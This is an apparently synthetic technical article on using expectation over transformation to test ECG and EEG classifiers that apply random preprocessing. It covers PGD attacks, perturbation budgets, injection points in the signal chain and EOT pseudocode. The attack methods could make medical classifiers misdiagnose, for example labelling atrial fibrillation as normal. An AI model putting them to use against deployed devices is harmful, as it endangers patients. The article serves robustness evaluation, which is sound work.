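# Expectation over transformation as a test of physiological-signal classifiers with random preprocessing

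## Signal classifiers, adversarial perturbations and random preprocessing

Expectation over transformation (EOT) is a method for finding one small change to an input that misleads a classifier on average over many random alterations of that input. It comes from research on image classifiers, where evaluators use it to test models that randomly resize an image, shift it or add noise to it before labelling it. Classifiers of heart and brain recordings can contain similar random steps, and EOT can test whether those steps protect them from small misleading changes.

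### From electrodes to an array of numbers

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the electrical activity of the heart through electrodes on the skin. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* (Wiedeman and Wang, 2024) describes the three features of a healthy beat. The P wave appears when the upper chambers of the heart activate, the QRS complex when the lower chambers activate, and the T wave when the lower chambers recover. A lead is a view of this activity from a particular placement of electrodes. Clinical recordings traditionally have 12 leads, while wearable devices often have one.

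An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, with one channel per recording site. Doctors use it for diagnosis, and it is also the most common input to brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain signals into commands. In a motor-imagery task, for example, the classifier predicts which limb a person is imagining moving.

*AF Classification from a Short Single Lead ECG Recording* (Clifford, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes a competition to detect atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heart rhythm, in a public dataset of ECGs that people recorded at home by holding one electrode in each hand. The device sent the signal to a phone or tablet, which stored it at 300 samples per second, with frequencies from 0.5 to 40 Hz and a range of ±5 millivolts. A typical recording lasts 30 seconds, so it becomes an array of 9,000 voltages (30 × 300). The classifier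 must assign that array to one of four classes: normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, another rhythm, or too noisy to tell.

An EEG recording is represented as a grid with a row for each channel and a column for each moment. For one of the datasets in *On the Vulnerability of CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs*, Zhang and Wu (2019) started with 32 channels recorded at 2,048 Hz. They kept frequencies from 1 to 40 Hz, reduced the sampling rate to 256 Hz and extracted the second after each stimulus, giving 32 × 256 = 8,192 numbers per stimulus. They then subtracted the mean, divided by 10 and clipped the values to between −5 and 5.

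Automated ECG analysis began in the 1970s with hand-written rules, according to *Deep Neural Network Architectures for Electrocardiogram Classification* (2026), and for a long time classifiers worked on features that experts had designed. Neural networks that take in the array itself have increasingly replaced them. A typical chain now looks like this:

| Step | What it does | Result of a second run on the same input |
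|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Picks up a voltage at the skin | Each new measurement carries new noise; a stored recording stays as it is |
| Analogue and digital filtering | Removes frequencies outside a chosen band | Identical, unless the designer draws the filter at random |
| Resampling | Changes the number of samples per second | Identical |
| Normalisation | Rescales the values | Identical |
| Windowing | Cuts or pads the recording to a fixed length | Identical for a fixed starting point, different for a random one |
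| Augmentation (optional) | Adds noise, shifts or distorts the signal | Different, if it stays on at test time |
| Neural network | Computes a score for each class | Identical for an ordinary network with fixed weights |
| Label | Picks the class with the best score | Identical for the same scores |

Designers normally use augmentation only in training, to give the network more varied examples. If they leave it on after training, or draw the filter or the window at random, the chain contains *stochastic preprocessing*, a step before the classifier whose effect on a fixed input changes from run to run. Two runs on one recording may then produce different labels, so the designer also needs a decision rule to get a final label from the runs.

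### Adversarial perturbations and the attacker's access

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the classifier mislabel it while a person would still give it the same label. *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise* points out that ordinary interference can also cause errors by both clinicians and software. Interference is not designed to cause errors, but an attacker computes an adversarial perturbation from the classifier, so a model that is accurate despite muscle noise may still fail against a much smaller perturbation.

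An *untargeted* attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a *targeted* attack needs a particular wrong label. Han, Hu and colleagues (2019) used both on the competition data above in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*. Their attacks on normal, other and noisy recordings were untargeted, but their attacks on atrial fibrillation recordings targeted the label "normal", a mistake that could leave a patient at risk of stroke without treatment.

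Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. The taxonomy in NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) separates white-box from black-box attacks. A white-box attacker knows the model, its weights and its preprocessing, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the responses. Zhang and Wu add a gray-box case, in which the attacker has the training data but not the model, and trains a substitute model to attack instead. White-box access suits a designer who wants to know the worst case, since the designer already has this information, even if such access may seem unrealistic for a medical product. When the preprocessing is random, the white-box attacker knows the distribution of the random choices but not the choice the system will make at test time.

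### The perturbation budget

The *perturbation budget*, written ε, limits the size of the perturbation. Without a limit, the attack would be trivial, because an attacker could replace one person's ECG with another's. The budget usually bounds the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation δ, which is the largest change to any single sample, so ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε means that no voltage in the array changes by more than ε.

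The perturbation budget for a biosignal needs a unit, but papers report it inconsistently. Jia and Liao (2025), in *SCAR*, give 10 microvolts as an example of a standard limit for an imperceptible ECG perturbation, which is a thousandth of the 10-millivolt span of the competition recordings. They also report that this is too small for an effective universal perturbation (one meant to work on many recordings), because heartbeats vary so much between people. Han and colleagues write ε = 10 without a unit. Wiedeman and Wang kept that scale for one dataset and used ε = 0.025 for another, whose values they had rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

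These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing the scaling. The EEG preprocessing above divides by 10, so a budget of 0.1 after that step equals a budget of 1 before it. If each recording is instead divided by its own standard deviation, the conversion factor varies between recordings. Papers therefore need to report a budget's norm, its unit and the point in the processing chain where it applies.

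### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to search for a perturbation within the budget. Han and colleagues give the update for an untargeted attack as

$$x'_i = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{x'_{i-1} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x'_{i-1}),\, y)\right)\right\}, \qquad x'_0 = x.$$

Here x is the original recording, y is its true label, and x′ᵢ is the altered recording after i steps. The function f is the classifier, and the loss L grows as the classifier's scores move away from the true label. The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry for each sample in the recording, and the sign of that entry shows whether a small increase or decrease in the sample would raise the loss. The sign function keeps only this direction, as +1 or −1, and α is the step size. Clip moves any sample that differs from its original value by more than ε to the nearest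 permitted value.

For a 30-second ECG, each step computes 9,000 slopes, moves each voltage up or down by α, and trims any change that exceeds the budget. PGD-k means k such steps. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the desired label and subtracts the step, so that the loss for that label falls. Han and colleagues ran 20 steps with α = 1 and ε = 10. A voltage needs ten steps in one direction to reach the limit of that budget, so the other ten steps leave room to change direction.

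On an ECG, plain PGD produces square-wave artefacts that no heart would generate, and two specialists consulted by Han and colleagues picked out the altered recording in 95% of pairs. The team therefore optimised a perturbation smoothed with weighted averages of neighbouring time steps, and the specialists' success rate fell to 62%, not far above chance. The smoothed attack changed the diagnosis for 74% of the test recordings that the network had originally classified correctly.

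Later ECG results show how much measured robustness depends on the perturbation budget. In 2024 Wiedeman and Wang attacked a conventionally trained ensemble of three networks with averaged outputs. On the single-lead competition data, accuracy was 83.82% without an attack. It fell to 66.82% under PGD with ε = 10, which on its own would have made the ensemble look fairly robust, and to 2.81% with ε = 50.

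EEG classifiers have the same weakness, and recent work suggests that it extends beyond neural networks. *When Certificates Fail* (2026) applied PGD to recordings from nine people in a four-class motor-imagery task. Before the attack, EEGNet, a compact neural network, averaged 59% accuracy, and two older pipelines built on hand-designed filters and a linear classifier averaged 59% and 62%. Guessing would give 25%. Accuracy fell sharply as the perturbation budget grew, for the older pipelines as well as for EEGNet.

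Defences for EEG classifiers so far include adversarial training, in which the designer adds perturbed examples to the training data, and attempts to detect attacks (*SAFE*, 2026). *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure* (Chowdhury and Hossain, 2026) proposes a lightweight network and reports that it held up better than three established EEG models under gradient-based attacks. Defences that rely on randomness take a different approach, which came from work on images.

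### Why designers turned to randomness

Suppose the system applies a random transformation t_θ to the recording before classifying it. The symbol θ stands for everything the system draws at random, such as the size of a shift or the values of added noise, and the *transformation distribution* is the distribution from which it draws θ. In the notation of Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, the defended classifier is

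$$f_\theta(x) = f(t_\theta(x)).$$

PGD needs the gradient of a fixed function, but here the function changes with every draw of θ. The attacker can compute a perturbation that works for one θ, but the system will draw another. Successive PGD steps may also point in somewhat different directions because θ has changed.

Random preprocessing also appealed to designers because many adversarial perturbations are fragile. *Augmenting Model Robustness with Transformation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) recounts that small perturbations can stop working after natural transformations of the input, which suggested transforming every input as a precaution. Designers also hoped to enlarge the space that an attacker must search, as *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) puts it. Some designers could place the random step in front of an existing model without retraining.

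An early ECG result gives some reason to doubt the fragility argument. Han and colleagues added Gaussian noise to existing adversarial perturbations, with a standard deviation of half the perturbation limit, then smoothed the result and clipped it to that limit. This still produced adversarial examples for 87.6% of the recordings they had successfully attacked. The experiment did not test a random defence, because the attacker added the noise and the smoothing removed part of it, but it did show that these perturbations did not depend on an exact set of values.

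### Harder to fool, or harder to test?

*Robust accuracy* is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. An attack can prove that a damaging perturbation exists but not that none does, so robust accuracy is only as informative as the attack used to measure it. A random defence can get the same high score for either of two reasons. There may be no perturbation within the budget that works across most draws of θ, which would make the model more robust, or such a perturbation may exist but PGD missed it because the gradients kept changing, which would only make the model harder to test.

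*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) calls defences with random elements "notoriously difficult to evaluate". One reason is that the same perturbation can succeed on one run and fail on the next, so an evaluator has to measure how often it succeeds. This makes it difficult to choose between candidate perturbations.

The second explanation applied to a well-known image defence. Cihang Xie and colleagues resized each image at random, from 299 pixels across to at most 330, and placed it at random inside a 331-pixel frame, which allows 12,528 different patterns. Their strongest attack used a small fixed set of patterns and left the model with 32.8% accuracy on images it had originally classified correctly. They dismissed an attack over a wider range as "computationally impossible". Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018),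 found that the small-set attack had overfitted to its own patterns. They got past the defence with EOT, optimising one perturbation over the whole distribution. The number of patterns was a poor measure of how hard the defence was to attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that a perturbation that works on a moderate number of random choices will often work on the rest.

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) took three published image defences that use random noise, made a version of each with a fixed random seed so that every run used the same noise, and attacked both versions with PGD. For two of the defences, the fixed and random versions were about equally robust, in one case without averaging and in the other once the system averaged over a few noisy copies. The third, DiffPure, adds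 noise to an image and then cleans it with a generative model. Its robust accuracy was 88% with fresh noise and 67% with fixed noise. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the protection comes from the cleaning, which seems right, but this doesn't explain the difference of 21 percentage points. Fresh noise may have protected the images or disrupted the attack, and the two scores alone are not enough to tell which.

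## Where the perturbation enters the signal chain

A random filter can only disrupt a perturbation that passes through it. The *injection point*, the place in the signal chain where the attacker adds the perturbation, therefore determines whether a robustness test involves the random step. It also determines which ordinary steps, such as filtering and rescaling, change the perturbation before it reaches the network.

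### Three injection points

| Injection point | Access the attacker needs | Later steps that act on the perturbation | Natural unit for the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the body or sensor | A way to influence the voltage during the recording | The device's own filters and digitisation, then all software preprocessing | Microvolts at the electrode |
| In the stored recording | The ability to change a file or data transfer before preprocessing | Digital filtering, resampling, normalisation, windowing and any random step | Microvolts in the file |
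| In the array handed to the network | Access to the software, or to the link that carries preprocessed data to the model | None before the network | Normalised units |

An attacker at the sensor has to act before the signal is complete. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) note in *Tiny noise, big mistakes* that earlier attacks on time series needed the complete recording to compute a perturbation, and by then the system has already received the signal. They computed fixed perturbations from training data, so an attacker could start adding one as soon as a trial starts. Such a perturbation still has to line up with the signal, and one of theirs quickly lost its effect when it started late. The same problem arises in the physical ECG tests described later.

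Digitisation can also alter a perturbation at the sensor. If a device used 12 bits to cover the 10-millivolt span of the competition ECGs, it would round each voltage to a multiple of about 2.4 microvolts (10,000 / 4,096). Jia and Liao's example budget of 10 microvolts would then be only about four rounding steps.

An attacker who edits a stored recording has the whole signal and can align the perturbation with it exactly, although preprocessing may still apply a random filter or window afterwards. If the perturbation is added at the network input, the attacker controls every number the network receives.

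### How a linear filter changes the perturbation

Most filters for biosignals are linear, which means that filtering the sum of two signals gives the same result as filtering each one and adding the results. For a recording of fixed length, a matrix H can therefore represent the filter. If the attacker adds δ before the filter, the network receives

$$z = H(x + \delta) = Hx + H\delta.$$

The clean part of the input is the same as before, and the perturbation arrives as Hδ instead of δ. To find a good δ, the attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to δ. Write g for the gradient at the network input, ∇_z L. By the chain rule,

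$$\nabla_\delta L = H^{\top} g.$$

A filter that averages each sample with the one before it shows why the transpose appears. Raising sample 5 by one unit raises outputs 5 and 6 by half a unit each, so the slope for sample 5 is half of g₅ plus half of g₆. The transpose therefore averages each slope with the one after it. If the designer draws H at random, EOT averages this gradient over many draws.

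A notch filter, which removes a narrow band of frequencies, shows what the filter can cost the attacker. Mains electricity in many countries causes interference at 50 Hz, so suppose that the chain contains a 50 Hz notch filter and the attacker adds

$$\delta(t) = a\sin(2\pi \cdot 10t) + a\sin(2\pi \cdot 50t).$$

If a perturbation is the sum of a 10 Hz and a 50 Hz sine wave, each with amplitude a, then each wave carries half of the energy. An ideal notch filter removes the 50 Hz wave and leaves the 10 Hz wave unchanged, so half of the perturbation's energy never reaches the network. With the same total energy, the attacker could have used a single 10 Hz wave of amplitude √2·a, which would have reached the network with a 41% larger amplitude. An attacker who computes Hᵀg, where H is the filter matrix and g is the gradient at the network's input, accounts for this automatically, because the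 transposed filter also removes the 50 Hz component from the gradient.

This loss matters most when the budget limits energy, as the ℓ2 norm (the square root of the summed squares) does. The ℓ∞ budget of the previous section limits only the height of the perturbation, so it allows a 10 Hz square wave that switches between +ε and −ε. This square wave is the sum of a 10 Hz sine wave of amplitude 4ε/π, or about 1.27ε, and weaker sine waves at 30 Hz, 50 Hz and higher frequencies. The filter may remove the weaker waves, but the remaining 10 Hz wave is still larger than the largest pure sine wave the budget allows, which has amplitude ε. PGD's sign function tends to produce shapes like this square wave.

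Zhang and colleagues built a filter into their attack on a brain-computer interface for spelling. Each of the 40 on-screen characters flickered at its own rate, between 8 and 15.8 Hz, and the system detected the matching frequency in the EEG. They wrote the perturbation as δ = filt(r), where filt keeps only 7 to 90 Hz, and optimised r. The speller's own filter kept the same band, so it would leave the perturbation largely intact. For six of the eight people whose recordings they used, the attack produced the attacker's chosen character in 70% to 100% of trials. Gaussian noise of comparable energy had almost no effect.

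The same algebra applies to *spatial filters*, which combine channels to strengthen the signal relative to noise. *Transfer Learning for EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Wu, Xu and Lu, 2020) describes them as a usual part of EEG processing. Zhang and Wu attacked a motor-imagery classifier that used such a filter to reduce 22 channels to 8 and then converted the result to a spectrogram. Both steps are differentiable, so Zhang and Wu could propagate the gradient back to the EEG time series. The attack reduced average accuracy from 74% to 20%, while random noise reduced it only to 72%.

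### Normalisation and windowing

Dividing the signal by a fixed constant shrinks the perturbation and the gradient by the same factor. If the chain instead normalizes each recording by its own mean and standard deviation, the perturbation also changes those two values. This normalization removes any constant offset and any scaling of the whole recording by a positive number.

The order of steps also matters, because if normalisation comes before filtering, a frequency that the filter removes can still change the rest of the signal. *SeizureTransformer*, an EEG seizure detector by Wu, Zhao and Yener (2025), normalises each channel, then keeps frequencies from 0.5 to 120 Hz and applies notch filters at 1 Hz and 60 Hz. Suppose an attacker adds a 60 Hz sine wave whose amplitude equals the channel's standard deviation. The wave adds half as much power as the EEG already has, so the standard deviation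 grows by a factor of √1.5, or about 1.22. After the notch filter removes the wave, the rest of the EEG is still about 18% smaller than it would have been without the attack.

Windowing discards any part of the perturbation outside the window, and the gradient there is zero. Wu and colleagues use 60-second windows, each with 15,360 time steps and 19 channels. If windows overlap, a perturbation in the stored recording is the same in every window that includes a given moment. Attacking each window separately could give that moment different values in different windows, which no change to the recording could reproduce.

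### EEG attacks after preprocessing

Zhang and Wu placed their attack, which they called a *jamming module*, between signal processing and the model. They assumed the attacker could insert it there, arguing that many systems send preprocessed EEG to a computer, phone or cloud service for classification. The module added a single gradient-sign step of size ε to the EEG. It used the model's own prediction in place of the true label, since an attacker would not normally know what the person intended.

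To check whether the attack needed a carefully chosen perturbation, they also added noise of the same size, setting each value to +ε or −ε at random. The table gives their results for EEGNet, with a separate model trained and tested for each person. In the units of the preprocessed data, ε was 0.1 for the two-class tasks and 0.05 for motor imagery.

| Task | Classes | Accuracy on clean data | With random noise | Under attack |
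|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a response to a rare image | 2 | 82% | 82% | 19% |
| Detecting a response to an error | 2 | 77% | 77% | 24% |
| Motor imagery | 4 | 67% | 66% | 16% |

Across all the networks and tasks in this comparison, the largest drop from noise was about three percentage points. A small perturbation η changes the loss by about gᵀη, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The attack matches the sign of every entry in g, so all the contributions add up, while the random signs of noise make them mostly cancel. If all n entries of g have the same size, the attack has √n times the typical effect of the noise, or about 90 times for an array of 8,192 numbers.

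This comparison rules out the size of the disturbance as the cause of the errors, but it does not show how well the same attack would work before preprocessing. For the task with rare images, the chain had already limited the EEG to 1–40 Hz, but at 256 samples per second the jamming module could add frequencies up to 128 Hz. Random-sign noise spreads its energy evenly over that range, so a 1–40 Hz filter after the module would have removed about 70% of it.

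Such a filter would weaken the attack more for some networks than for others. Zhang and Wu found that, on this task, the perturbations for EEGNet were concentrated between 3 and 5 Hz, well inside the band. Those for another network, ShallowCNN, were spread almost evenly over time and frequency, so the filter would probably remove more of them.

*RobustSeiz* (Mohammadi and Zarei, 2026), a much newer test suite for seizure detectors, places the perturbation at the same point. It simulates equipment problems first, then adds ordinary noise, runs the detector's preprocessing, and adds the adversarial perturbation last. The adversarial perturbation, unlike the noise, therefore does not pass through the filters.

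Their noise results for SeizureTransformer on a large hospital dataset fit the notch example. The detector found 57% of seizures without added noise and 59% with an added 60 Hz wave whose amplitude equaled the recording's root-mean-square amplitude. That wave has half the recording's power, so the signal-to-noise ratio was 3 decibels. White noise, which spreads its energy over all frequencies, reduced detection to 39% at 2 decibels and 44% at 5 decibels. Noise of similar energy thus had very different effects depending on whether the detector's filters removed it.

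Four band-pass settings in the suite left every score in the full test identical to the baseline, even when the filter should have removed everything above 25 Hz. The software may not have applied the filter in those runs, so these results need caution. Scores did change with the strength of mains interference and white noise.

The adversarial attacks did far more damage with small changes. At ε = 0.01 in the normalised window, a single gradient-sign step raised false alarms from 16.7 to 241 per 24 hours. Mohammadi and Zarei define this attack mode as pushing predictions away from seizure, which should reduce false alarms, so the direction labels may be reversed. Their PGD attack took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move a value by at most 0.1 from its starting point. Its results for budgets of 0.5 and above are therefore poor estimates of what an attacker could do with those budgets.

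The paper acknowledges that its adversarial budget is not calibrated in microvolts. The 60 Hz wave and the adversarial perturbation differ in size, shape and injection point, so the gap between their effects cannot be attributed to any one of these.

### Is the later placement always the worst case?

An attack at the network input may seem like the worst case, because no filter can weaken the perturbation. This is only guaranteed if the later attacker can reproduce everything that the earlier attacker could make the network receive. For a linear filter, the condition is

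$$\{H\delta : \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon_{\text{before}}\} \subseteq \{\eta : \|\eta\| \le \varepsilon_{\text{after}}\},$$

where η is the perturbation at the network input. The condition holds if both budgets use the ℓ2 norm with the same unit and limit, and the filter never increases the energy of a signal. The later attacker can then do everything that the earlier attacker can, and can also use the frequencies that the filter removes.

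With an ℓ∞ budget, the condition can fail even for a filter that amplifies no frequency. An ideal filter that removes everything above 20 Hz turns the 10 Hz square wave described earlier, which has height ε, into a sine wave of height 1.27ε. An attacker at the network input with the same ε could not add that wave. If the network is especially sensitive to 10 Hz, a perturbation added before the filter could do more damage than one added at the network input.

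Rescaling can make a much larger difference. If the chain divides a channel by its standard deviation of 20 microvolts, a budget of 0.1 at the network input corresponds to 2 microvolts in the recording. An attacker with a budget of 10 microvolts before preprocessing could make changes up to five times as large at frequencies that the filter passes unchanged.

Some preprocessing also rescales different parts of the signal by different amounts. In *Alignment-Based Adversarial Training (ABAT) for Improving the Robustness and Accuracy of EEG-Based BCIs*, Chen, Wang and Wu (2024) first aligned recordings from different people or sessions by multiplying the channels by a matrix that evens out their average power and removes correlations between them. If one combination of channels has four times the average power of another, a perturbation along the weaker combination is twice as large after alignment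 as an equal perturbation along the stronger one. They generated their adversarial training examples after alignment, so a fixed perturbation budget corresponds to different limits for different combinations of channels in the original recording.

A weak attack can make the later placement look more dangerous than it is, as a result from Zhang and Wu shows. They averaged ten EEG responses to the same image before classification, which raised EEGNet's accuracy to 96%. Accuracy fell to 25% when they attacked each response separately and then averaged them, and to 4% when they attacked the average directly with the same ε of 0.1.

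However, an attacker could add the same perturbation to all ten responses, and the average would then contain exactly that perturbation. Averaging also cannot produce a change larger than ε. The strongest attack is therefore equally strong at both points. The gap arose because the earlier attack ignored the averaging. On a live signal, though, the attacker would have to choose the perturbation before seeing all ten responses.

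An attack applied after preprocessing tests only the network and may use frequencies that the real chain would filter out. An attack applied before preprocessing tests the whole chain, under a perturbation budget that applies to the recording a doctor might inspect, but it needs usable gradients through every step.

An attack that adds its perturbation after a random preprocessing step bypasses the defence. With the order of operations in *RobustSeiz*, for example, a random filter in the detector's preprocessing would run before the adversarial perturbation was added. A low score in that test would show that the network is vulnerable without the filter's protection, but not whether the filter helps.

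## How expectation over transformation works

EOT was invented to make an adversarial image that would still work after someone printed it and photographed it from an odd angle, not to test random preprocessing.

### The original objective

An ordinary targeted attack looks for the altered image x′ that maximises log P(y\* | x′), where P is the probability that the classifier gives to the attacker's chosen class y\*. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, observed that such images often stop working after a small change of viewpoint, so they put the variation into the optimisation. If T is a distribution of transformations and t is one draw from it, the problem becomes

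$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\log P(y^* \mid t(x'))\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[d(t(x'), t(x))\right] < \epsilon.$$

The first expectation is the average log-probability of the target class over all transformations. The second is the average distance d between the altered image and the original after both are transformed. Athalye and colleagues measured distance after the transformation because they also worked with solid objects, where x is a surface texture and t(x) is a picture of the object. A viewer would notice changes in the picture, however large or small they were in the texture file.

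Measuring distance after the transformation would suit a biosignal less well. If a filter always removes 50 Hz, a 50 Hz perturbation of any size has zero distance after filtering, yet anyone who opened the stored recording would see it. The later work on random defences limited the size of the perturbation itself, and a test of biosignal preprocessing can do the same.

To solve the problem, Athalye and colleagues replaced the hard limit with a penalty:

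$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\log P(y^* \mid t(x')) - \lambda\, d(t(x'), t(x))\right].$$

A larger λ penalises visible changes more heavily. They used Euclidean distance in LAB for d, because LAB is a colour space in which people see equal distances as roughly equal differences in colour.

Because the objective averages log-probabilities rather than probabilities, it favours perturbations that work reasonably well under every transformation. Suppose there are two equally likely transformations. One perturbation gives the target class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01, and another gives it 0.4 under both. The first has the higher average probability (0.455 against 0.40), but the second has a much higher average log-probability (−0.92 against −2.36).

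By contrast, an untargeted attack that maximizes the usual cross-entropy loss, −log P(y) for the true label y, tends to favor perturbations that work very well under some transformations over ones that work under all of them. Suppose a task has two classes and two equally likely transformations. A perturbation that gives the true label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.0001 changes the predicted label only half the time, but its average loss is 4.66. A perturbation that gives the true label a probability of 0.2 under both transformations changes the prediction every time, but its average loss is only 1.61, so the attack would choose the first. An evaluator who uses EOT with this loss should therefore also count how often the predicted label changes.

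### Experiments on images and solid objects

The image experiments used InceptionV3, a standard classifier with 78% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Athalye and colleagues took the first 1,000 validation images and chose a wrong target class for each at random. They simulated printing and photographing these images rather than physically printing them. The simulation rescaled each image by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4, rotated it by up to 22.5 degrees either way, shifted it, changed its brightness and added Gaussian noise.

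They then tested each altered image on 1,000 random transformations. The classifier labelled the transformed originals correctly 70.0% of the time. It gave the altered images their target label 96.4% of the time on average and the correct label 0.9% of the time.

For solid objects, the transformation was the rendering process, which turns a texture into a picture of the object from some position. The team took ten 3D models, including a dog, a sofa and a taxi, chose 20 random target classes for each, and optimised a texture for each pairing, 200 in all. Each step averaged the loss over 40 rendered views. Because new views were slow to compute, the team reused up to 80% of the views from one step in the next.

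The average success rate across 100 new views per object was 83.4%, but some of the 200 textures did far worse. The perturbations were also larger, with about 100 times the average distance per pixel in the image experiment. Athalye and colleagues report that a wider distribution generally needs a larger perturbation, since the same perturbation has to work under more conditions.

Finally, they 3D-printed a turtle with the target "rifle" and a baseball with the target "espresso". For these they added camera noise, stronger lighting changes and printer colour errors to the distribution. They photographed each object 100 times while walking around it. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16 and labelled it correctly in 2. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59, gave it another wrong label in 31 and labelled it correctly in 10.

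These counts don't estimate the expectation in the objective, because they cover only two objects and the photographs did not come from a defined distribution. They do show that a rough model of the variation can be good enough, since the perturbations remained effective under real lighting and colour errors that the simulation only approximated.

### Using EOT against random defences

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner describe the second use of EOT in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. If a system randomly transforms its input to stop attacks, the attacker can treat that transformation exactly like a change of camera angle. They applied this idea to defences from one 2018 machine-learning conference, and three of those defences relied on randomness.

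The resizing and padding defence of Xie and colleagues was one of them. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) notes that it had come second in a 2017 robustness competition. Guo and colleagues had proposed several transformations, two of them random. One dropped random pixels and filled the gaps smoothly, and the other, image quilting, rebuilt the image from small patches of clean images. Dhillon and colleagues left the input unchanged and switched off random units inside the network, a method called stochastic activation pruning.

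| Defence | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under the new attack | Budget of the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel dropping and quilting (Guo and colleagues) | Over 60% for the strongest versions | 0% | Root-mean-square change of 0.05 |
| Random resizing and padding (Xie and colleagues) | 32.8% of images the model first got right | 0.0% | ℓ∞, ε = 0.031 |
| Stochastic activation pruning (Dhillon and colleagues) | Tested only with a single gradient step | 9%, then 0% | ℓ∞, ε = 0.015, then 0.031 |

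Pixel values ranged from 0 to 1, so ε = 0.031 allows a change of about 3% of the range. For the resizing defence, an image counted as broken only if the classifier got it wrong on all ten runs. This is a strict test, since a perturbation that works on 90% of draws would pass it only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The attack on the pruned network averaged ten gradients at each step. Pixel dropping and quilting are not differentiable, so the attack on them combined EOT with BPDA.

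Guo and colleagues had thought it important that an attacker lacks access to the random choices at test time. The new attack worked without that access, using only knowledge of how the system made the choices.

The two uses share an objective but differ in what the evaluator knows about the distribution. With a printed turtle, or an ECG whose timing the attacker can't control, nobody chose the variation or can write down its exact distribution. The attacker has to approximate it, and only a test under real conditions can show whether the approximation was good. With a random defence, the designer wrote the code that makes the draws, so a white-box evaluator can sample from the true distribution. If the attack then fails, a poor guess about the randomness isn't the reason, although the optimisation may still have been too weak. A biosignal classifier can face both kinds of randomness at once,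 for example when a perturbation with uncertain timing passes through a random filter.

An early test on a different task gave a similar result. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) examined a network that labels every pixel of an image. Random, non-differentiable transformations of the input appeared to protect the network, but they no longer helped once the attack averaged the gradient over ten samples.

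EOT is still a standard test for image defences. In *DRIFT* (2025), EOT combined with BPDA reduced BaRT, a defence that applies many random transformations, to less than 10% robust accuracy on two of the networks. The new defence in the same paper kept 60% on one network under the same kind of attack. Its designers ran that attack themselves, so 60% is an upper limit, and a stronger attack could lower it.

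A defence is not more robust just because EOT takes longer to break it, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* argued. If two defences are equally robust and one takes ten seconds to attack instead of one, the extra time does not make it more robust. Some designers still count that time as protection. *MOAT* (2026), which defends image models against inputs designed to slow them down, argues correctly that its random resizing makes an attacker spend much more time estimating gradients, but treats this as a strength of the defence.

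### One attack step

EOT changes only one part of PGD, the gradient. In the notation of the earlier sections, EOT-m computes

$$g = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla_\delta L\left(f(t_{\theta_i}(x+\delta)),\, y\right), \qquad \delta \leftarrow \mathrm{Clip}_\epsilon\left\{\delta + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g)\right\},$$

where θ₁ to θₘ are separate draws from the transformation distribution and Clip trims every sample of δ to between −ε and ε. As pseudocode for an untargeted attack:

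```
delta = 0
repeat k times:
    g = 0
    repeat m times:
        theta = new draw from the transformation distribution
        z     = t_theta(x + delta)        # random preprocessing
        loss  = L(f(z), y)                # network and loss
        g     = g + gradient of loss with respect to delta
    delta = delta + alpha * sign(g / m)   # step
    delta = clip(delta, -eps, eps)        # projection
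return delta
```

The gradient in the inner loop has to run back through the network and then through the transformation, to the point where the perturbation entered. What happens in that last part depends on the transformation:

- A linear filter H multiplies the gradient by its transpose, Hᵀ, as in the previous section.
- A shift that delays the recording by 12 samples moves the gradient 12 samples earlier, so that each slope lines up again with the voltage it belongs to.
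- Noise that doesn't depend on the signal leaves the gradient as it is on the way back. It still matters, because the network computes its slopes at a slightly different input each time.

Averaging keeps the slopes that agree across draws and tends to cancel those that depend on a particular draw. The attack should average the slopes before taking the sign, because the reverse order can change the result. If three draws give slopes of +0.1, +0.1 and −1 for one voltage, their average is −0.27 and the attack should lower that voltage. Averaging the signs instead would raise it.

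An EOT-10 attack with 20 steps needs 200 gradients, while plain PGD needs 20. The right choice of m depends on how much the gradients vary. After the attack, the evaluator should test δ on new draws, as Athalye and colleagues did.

EOT changes only the gradient, so it can be combined with many other attacks. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) call it a "meta-optimization" for this reason in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes a software library that implements EOT as a wrapper around the classifier. The wrapper returns predictions and gradients averaged over random transformations, which an attack can use in place of the classifier's own.

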